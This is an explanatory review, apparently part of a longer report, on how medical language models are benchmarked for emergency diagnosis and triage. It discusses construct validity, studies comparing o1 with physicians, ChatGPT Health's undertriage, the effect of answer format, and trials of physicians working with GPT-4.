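*Development of a Framework for Evaluating Large Language Model Safety and Reliability* criticizes overall accuracy for treating all errors as interchangeable. The survey by Srirag and colleagues applies this criticism to the ED, where underestimating a patient who needs intensive care is far worse than overestimating one who needs an ordinary ward. For triage, it recommends measures such as weighted kappa, which ER-Reason already uses for belief updates. Weighted kappa would be an improvement, but its usual forms are symmetric. They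 penalize rating a level 2 patient as level 3 and rating a level 3 patient as level 2 equally, although only the first error may make a patient wait too long.

EDBench-CP has a more direct measure, the dangerous-miss rate, which is the share of patients with a time-critical condition, such as a heart attack, lung clot or torn aorta, whom the model badly misdiagnosed. Qwen3.8-27B had the best average score for diagnosis but missed 30.2% of these patients, while Qwen3.6-35B-A3B scored slightly lower and missed 24.5%. The gap is only eight patients out of 139, so it could be due to chance. The rate also ignores false alarms, so a model could lower it by diagnosing everyone with a heart attack.

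Any fixed set of weights involves a judgement about how much harm an unnecessary admission does, and that harm varies by hospital. In a full department, the extra patient may take the bed that someone with a heart attack needs. Benchmark developers could publish how often each kind of error occurs, so that each hospital can apply its own weights.

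## Do benchmark scores carry over to real patients?

Benchmark scores carry over only in part. In a study of 76 emergency patients, a language model that read the hospital's records named the right diagnosis more often than two physicians who read the same records. In two randomized trials that used written cases, access to a model improved doctors' performance in one but not in the other. None of these studies measured whether patients' health improved. A model can do well alone without helping the doctors who use it, and a better answer on a written case may not change what happens to a patient, so a model's accuracy, its usefulness to doctors and its effect on patients need to be tested separately.

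### What construct validity means

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures what it is supposed to measure. The term comes from psychology, where researchers test for things they cannot observe directly, such as depression. *Medical Large Language Model Benchmarks Should Prioritize Construct Validity* (Alaa, Hartvigsen and colleagues, 2025) argues that medical benchmarks also try to measure something that cannot be observed directly. Scores on a valid benchmark should predict how well models do with real patients, models that rank high on it should also rank high in the clinic, and its questions should cover the work doctors do.

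Alaa and colleagues tested whether scores on MedQA, the licensing-exam benchmark, carry over to real patients. The answer to each MedQA question is a drug or a diagnosis. For each question, they found ten progress notes from a large academic hospital in which a doctor had written the same drug or diagnosis in the assessment and plan, and they tested whether models reached that decision for the real patient. GPT-4 answered 71% of the exam questions correctly but only 28% of the matched cases. Llama 3 scored 54% on the exam questions and 48% on the matched cases.

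Alaa and colleagues then looked only at cases matched to questions the model had answered correctly. GPT-4 got 29% of these cases right, so a correct exam answer barely predicted how it would do on a similar patient. Across the seven models in their results, the correlation between exam and case scores is close to zero, although they call it modest.

The experiment has weaknesses. MedQA offers answer options and the real cases did not, GPT-4 often gave no answer to the real notes, and two patients with the same diagnosis may have little else in common. All seven models are old. The method is more useful than the numbers, because any hospital could repeat it on its own records and publish the results without releasing them. ER-Reason, which Alaa also co-authored, uses real notes and links the questions within a case to try to improve construct validity. Whether models with higher ER-Reason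 scores do better on other patients would have to be tested separately.

### Exam scores and practice scores

Gong, Bang and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge-Practice Performance Gap in Clinical Large Language Models*, reviewed 39 benchmarks and classed 21 as tests of knowledge, 15 as tests of practice and three as a mixture. Leading models scored 84% to 90% on the knowledge benchmarks and 45% to 69% on the practice benchmarks. Gong and colleagues conclude that exam scores are misleading evidence that a model is ready for the clinic.

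The direction of this gap is believable, but its size means little because the scores come from different models and measure different things. The DiagnosisArena figure is the share of difficult published cases that a model diagnosed exactly. The HealthBench figure is the share of points earned on physicians' marking schemes, so a model that scores 60% there is not clearly worse than one that scores 85% on an exam. The knowledge benchmarks are also mostly multiple choice, a format that doubled o1's accuracy on DiagnosisArena. Gong and colleagues cite a more useful comparison from earlier work, in which diagnostic accuracy fell from 82% on written cases to 63% when models had to converse with a patient.

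The review also missed many benchmarks. Its 39 include none of the ten in the ER-Reason comparison table, and its search of PubMed, the main index of medical research, returned only four records.

### o1 and two physicians on 76 emergency patients

Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, tested OpenAI's o1 models on five collections of written cases and on real emergency patients. An earlier version of the paper, *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2024), describes the emergency part in more detail. The researchers drew 80 patients at random from a two-week period at Beth Israel Deaconess, all of whom had gone from the emergency department to a general medical ward or the medical ICU. The published analysis covers 76 of them.

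The researchers took the text in each patient's record at three points:

1. At triage, they took the nurse's note, the complaint, the vital signs, the urgency rating and the nurse's presumptive diagnosis.
2. After the emergency physician's evaluation, they took that physician's history, examination and written reasoning, along with laboratory results and imaging reports.
3. At admission, they took the admitting doctor's history, examination, assessment and plan.

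At each point, o1, GPT-4o and two specialists in internal medicine listed up to five diagnoses. Two other internists had read each patient's whole record, including later visits, and agreed on a final diagnosis. They scored every list from 0 to 5 without knowing who wrote it, and a 4 or 5 meant the list contained the exact diagnosis or one very close to it. The blinding worked, because one rater answered "can't tell" 84% of the time and the other 94% when asked whether a list came from a person or a model.

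| Point in the visit | o1 | Physician 1 | Physician 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triage | 67.1% | 55.3% | 50.0% |
| Emergency physician's evaluation | 72.4% | 61.8% | 52.6% |
| Admission | 81.6% | 78.9% | 69.7% |

o1 outperformed the better physician by nine patients at triage and by two at admission. Brodeur and colleagues found significant differences only at the first two assessment points, not at admission. The raters gave a list exactly the same score only 54% of the time (kappa 0.51), which is another reason to ignore the small gap at admission.

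These results are much better evidence than an exam score, because nobody had tidied up the records or picked the patients for being interesting. On 70 of the *New England Journal of Medicine* conferences that CPC-Bench also draws on, o1-preview listed the exact or a very close diagnosis in 88.6% of cases. o1 did so for 67% to 82% of the emergency patients. The comparison is rough, because the two models differ slightly and the conference lists could include more than five diagnoses, but some drop is to be expected between published cases and ordinary records.

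The two physicians in the study were internists, not emergency physicians, and they never saw the patients. Nobody scored the diagnoses of the doctors who treated the patients, so the study can't show that o1 would have caught anything those doctors missed. The model also read the treating staff's reasoning. For the woman with chest pain, the second set of text would include the CT report and the emergency physician's reasons for suspecting a clot. Since everyone in the sample was admitted, the study didn't test whether the model can recognise patients who can safely go home.

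Adam Rodman, one of the study's senior authors, told Michigan Public in *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026) that the model "works for making diagnoses in the real world". His claim is fair if a diagnosis means a list of possibilities drawn from a written record. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model*, Gustavo Carneiro of the University of Surrey objected to the press release's reference to emergency room decisions, because the task was to give a second opinion, not to manage a patient. Brodeur and colleagues accept this in the paper and call the experiment a proof of concept. Mehandru and colleagues understate the study when they say its strong results came from curated cases rather than real documentation, which overlooks the emergency patients.

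Two physicians graded how well o1-preview set out its reasoning on 20 written teaching cases. It earned full marks for 78 of 80 responses, compared with 28 of 80 for senior doctors. But at the triage stage of the same cases, it did not list significantly more than the senior doctors did of the dangerous diagnoses that must not be missed.

A smaller study, *Evaluating DeepSeek in Real-World Clinical Scenarios on Performance and Safeguards* (Yang, Tian and colleagues, 2026), gave seven models from early 2025 the admission notes of 47 patients from ten other hospitals, all in China. The two best models reached the right diagnosis for 30 of the 47 patients (64%).

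### The 52% figure for ChatGPT Health

ChatGPT Health, which OpenAI launched in January 2026, gives advice straight to the public, so no clinician is there to catch a mistake. In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) tested it within days of its launch. They wrote 30 scenarios in two versions, one with only symptoms and history and one that added findings such as laboratory results. They then varied the patient's race and sex, any obstacles to getting care, and whether a friend or relative had played down or exaggerated the symptoms. With 16 variants of each of the 60 cases, they collected 960 responses.

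ChatGPT Health had to choose one of four triage levels, from "monitor at home" to "go to the emergency department now", much like the levels in AcuityBench. It undertriaged 52% of the emergencies, in each case recommending that the patient see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours.

That percentage is 33 of 64 responses, all from four cases covering two illnesses, an asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood). ChatGPT Health undertriaged the asthma patient in 88% of responses (28 of the 33 errors) and the patient with ketoacidosis in 16%. In a separate set of textbook emergencies (stroke, meningitis, a severe allergic reaction and a tear in the aorta), it made no such errors in 128 responses.

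In its explanations for the asthma case, ChatGPT Health mentioned the patient's slightly raised carbon dioxide, an early sign of failing breathing, but wrongly discounted it because the patient could still speak in full sentences. Undertriage in the emergencies was 56% with laboratory results and 47% without them, though the difference could easily be chance.

In the study, ChatGPT Health also told 65% of patients who could have stayed at home to see a doctor. In borderline cases, its recommendation changed in 13% of responses when the case included a remark from friends or family, compared with 3% when it did not. Messages offering help in a crisis appeared inconsistently when patients described suicidal thoughts, and in one case a set of normal laboratory results stopped them from appearing.

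### Did the exam format cause the failures?

Ramaswamy and colleagues told ChatGPT Health to pick a letter, use only the information in the message and ask no questions. Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) suspected that this format caused many of the model's errors, and ran two experiments to test this in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*.

The first study tested five general models on 17 of its own scenarios. The models scored 6.4 points higher when they received messages written as a patient would write them and could answer freely. The largest effect came from one asthma scenario, which the researchers ran 25 times in each format. Gemini 3.1 Pro never chose the emergency department when it had to pick a letter and always recommended it when it could write an answer. GPT-5.2 chose it in four of 25 runs when it had to pick a letter and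 recommended it in all 25 when it could write an answer. Two Claude models were right every time in both formats.

The second experiment tested six models on Ramaswamy's own 60 cases and had the opposite result. The last column covers the four emergency cases that the 52% figure is based on.

| Wording of the case | Form of the answer | Within the accepted level, all cases | Emergencies undertriaged |
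|---|---|---|---|
| Original | One letter, with the original instructions | 81.8% | 16.7% |
| Original | Free text | 80.6% | 35.4% |
| Rewritten as a patient's message | Free text | 78.7% | 50.0% |
| Rewritten as a patient's message | One letter | 84.4% | 20.8% |

Free-text answers made the models look worse at emergencies. All the undertriaged free-text answers to the patient-style messages were one urgency level too low. They typically told the patient to see someone the same day, and to go to the emergency department if, for example, a blood sugar reading was high. Two language models then had to assign each conditional plan one of four urgency levels, and they chose "within 24 to 48 hours" for these. A physician who reviewed 23 of the models' answers rated 20 as safe.

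Some of Ramaswamy's claim still holds. Fraile Navarro and colleagues could not test ChatGPT Health, which was unavailable in their region, so their study doesn't contradict the finding that in January 2026 it usually told this asthma patient to see a doctor in a day or two. They also ran only the plain version of each case, so they didn't test the results on friends' remarks and crisis messages. But 52% is a poor estimate of how many emergencies a chatbot would miss, since ChatGPT Health itself undertriaged only one of the four cases in their plain versions.

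The general claim that the exam format caused the failures has not held up, as Fraile Navarro and colleagues acknowledge in their revised paper. But changing the format can still move the measured rate from 17% to 50% with the same cases and models. The direction of the effect also depends on the model. In *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?* (2026), a follow-up with small open models, multiple choice helped two models and hurt a third.

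The free-text errors are not only a scoring problem. In AcuityBench, all 12 models also understated urgency more often in free replies, and advice to go to hospital "if" something happens works only when the patient can check for it. Ramaswamy's three physicians, who agreed closely across the cases, put the asthma patient at the most urgent level, but the single physician who audited Fraile Navarro's results did not. More physicians would have to rate the case to settle the disagreement. A better test would also let the model ask questions and give it scripted answers, which Fraile Navarro and colleagues consider the most important missing experiment.

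### Do physicians do better with a model?

In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 50 physicians to work on written cases with or without GPT-4. Both groups could use their normal resources, such as medical reference sites and Google, and had an hour for up to six cases. The cases were based on real patients and had never been published, so GPT-4 could not have seen them in training.

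The scoring covered more than it does in most benchmarks. For each case, physicians listed three possible diagnoses with the findings for and against each one, then gave a final diagnosis and up to three next steps. Graders awarded points for every part without knowing which group the physician was in.

The physicians' median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, an adjusted difference of 2 points (95% confidence interval −4 to 8). *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, points out that this rules out a large benefit but not a modest one. GPT-4 alone had a median score of 92% and, after adjustment, scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it. The physicians who used GPT-4 gained little or nothing from it, perhaps because they wrote poor prompts or stuck to their first impressions, but the trial did not test these explanations. The researchers had refined their own prompt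 before running GPT-4 alone.

The second trial had a different result. In *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks* (2025), Goh and others gave 92 physicians five cases about management decisions, such as which tests to order, how to treat the patient and how to handle the risks. The physicians received new information in stages. Those with GPT-4 averaged 43.0 out of 100 and those without it 35.7, an adjusted gain of 6.5 points (95% confidence interval 2.7 to 10.2). The physicians with GPT-4 also spent about two minutes longer on each case.

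Part of the gain may come from longer answers, which scored higher because the marking scheme gave credit for good suggestions and did not deduct points for bad ones. Adjusting for length reduced the gain to 3.7 points. Graders judged 7.7% of answers written with GPT-4 and 7.5% of those written without it as likely to lead to severe harm.

The trials differ in their tasks, scoring and cases, so it is hard to say why only one found a benefit. Management questions may give physicians more chances to benefit from a reminder of something they forgot. GPT-4 alone scored 43.7 in the second trial, almost the same as the physicians who used it, so there is no sign that physicians using the model did better than the model alone.

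Both trials tested a model from 2023. Brodeur and colleagues later gave o1-preview the same five management cases, and its median score was 89%, compared with 42% for GPT-4. The marking scheme tolerates bad suggestions, which probably inflates a thorough model's score, but a gap of that size suggests that doctors today would have much better advice to draw on. They may not follow it, though, and the first trial shows that doctors' answers can be much worse than those of the model they are using.

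The trials and the ChatGPT Health study, which Mehandru and colleagues cite as real-world prospective evaluations, were prospective but all used written cases. Only the emergency part of Brodeur's study used patients' actual records, and it did so after the doctors had made their decisions.

### Do patients do better?

A model's suggestion has to pass through several steps before it helps a patient. Suppose o1 had put a lung clot at the top of its list when the woman with chest pain reached triage. The suggestion could have saved her life if her emergency physician had not thought of a clot, but it would have changed nothing if the physician was already going to order the CT scan. And if the model suggested a clot for everyone with sharp chest pain, many people with strained muscles would get unnecessary scans, and she might wait longer for hers.

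Finding out which of these effects is largest requires a trial with real patients, and it has to be large because serious errors are uncommon. As an invented example, if 5% of emergency patients came to harm from a wrong or late diagnosis and a model cut this to 4%, a trial would need roughly 6,700 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. That is far more than the 76 patients in Brodeur's study.

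Such trials are slow, and Mehandru and colleagues use this as an argument for benchmarks, since o1-preview was out of date before the *Science* paper appeared. Brodeur and colleagues think the high scores make trials more urgent. These views are compatible, because a hospital could randomly choose the shifts on which emergency physicians get a second opinion from a model, and replace the model whenever a better one comes out. The trial would then test the practice of getting second opinions from a model rather than any one version of the model. If the researchers also ran each version on a benchmark such as ER-Reason, they could see whether patients did better on the shifts with higher-scoring models, which is the kind of validity check Alaa and colleagues ask for.
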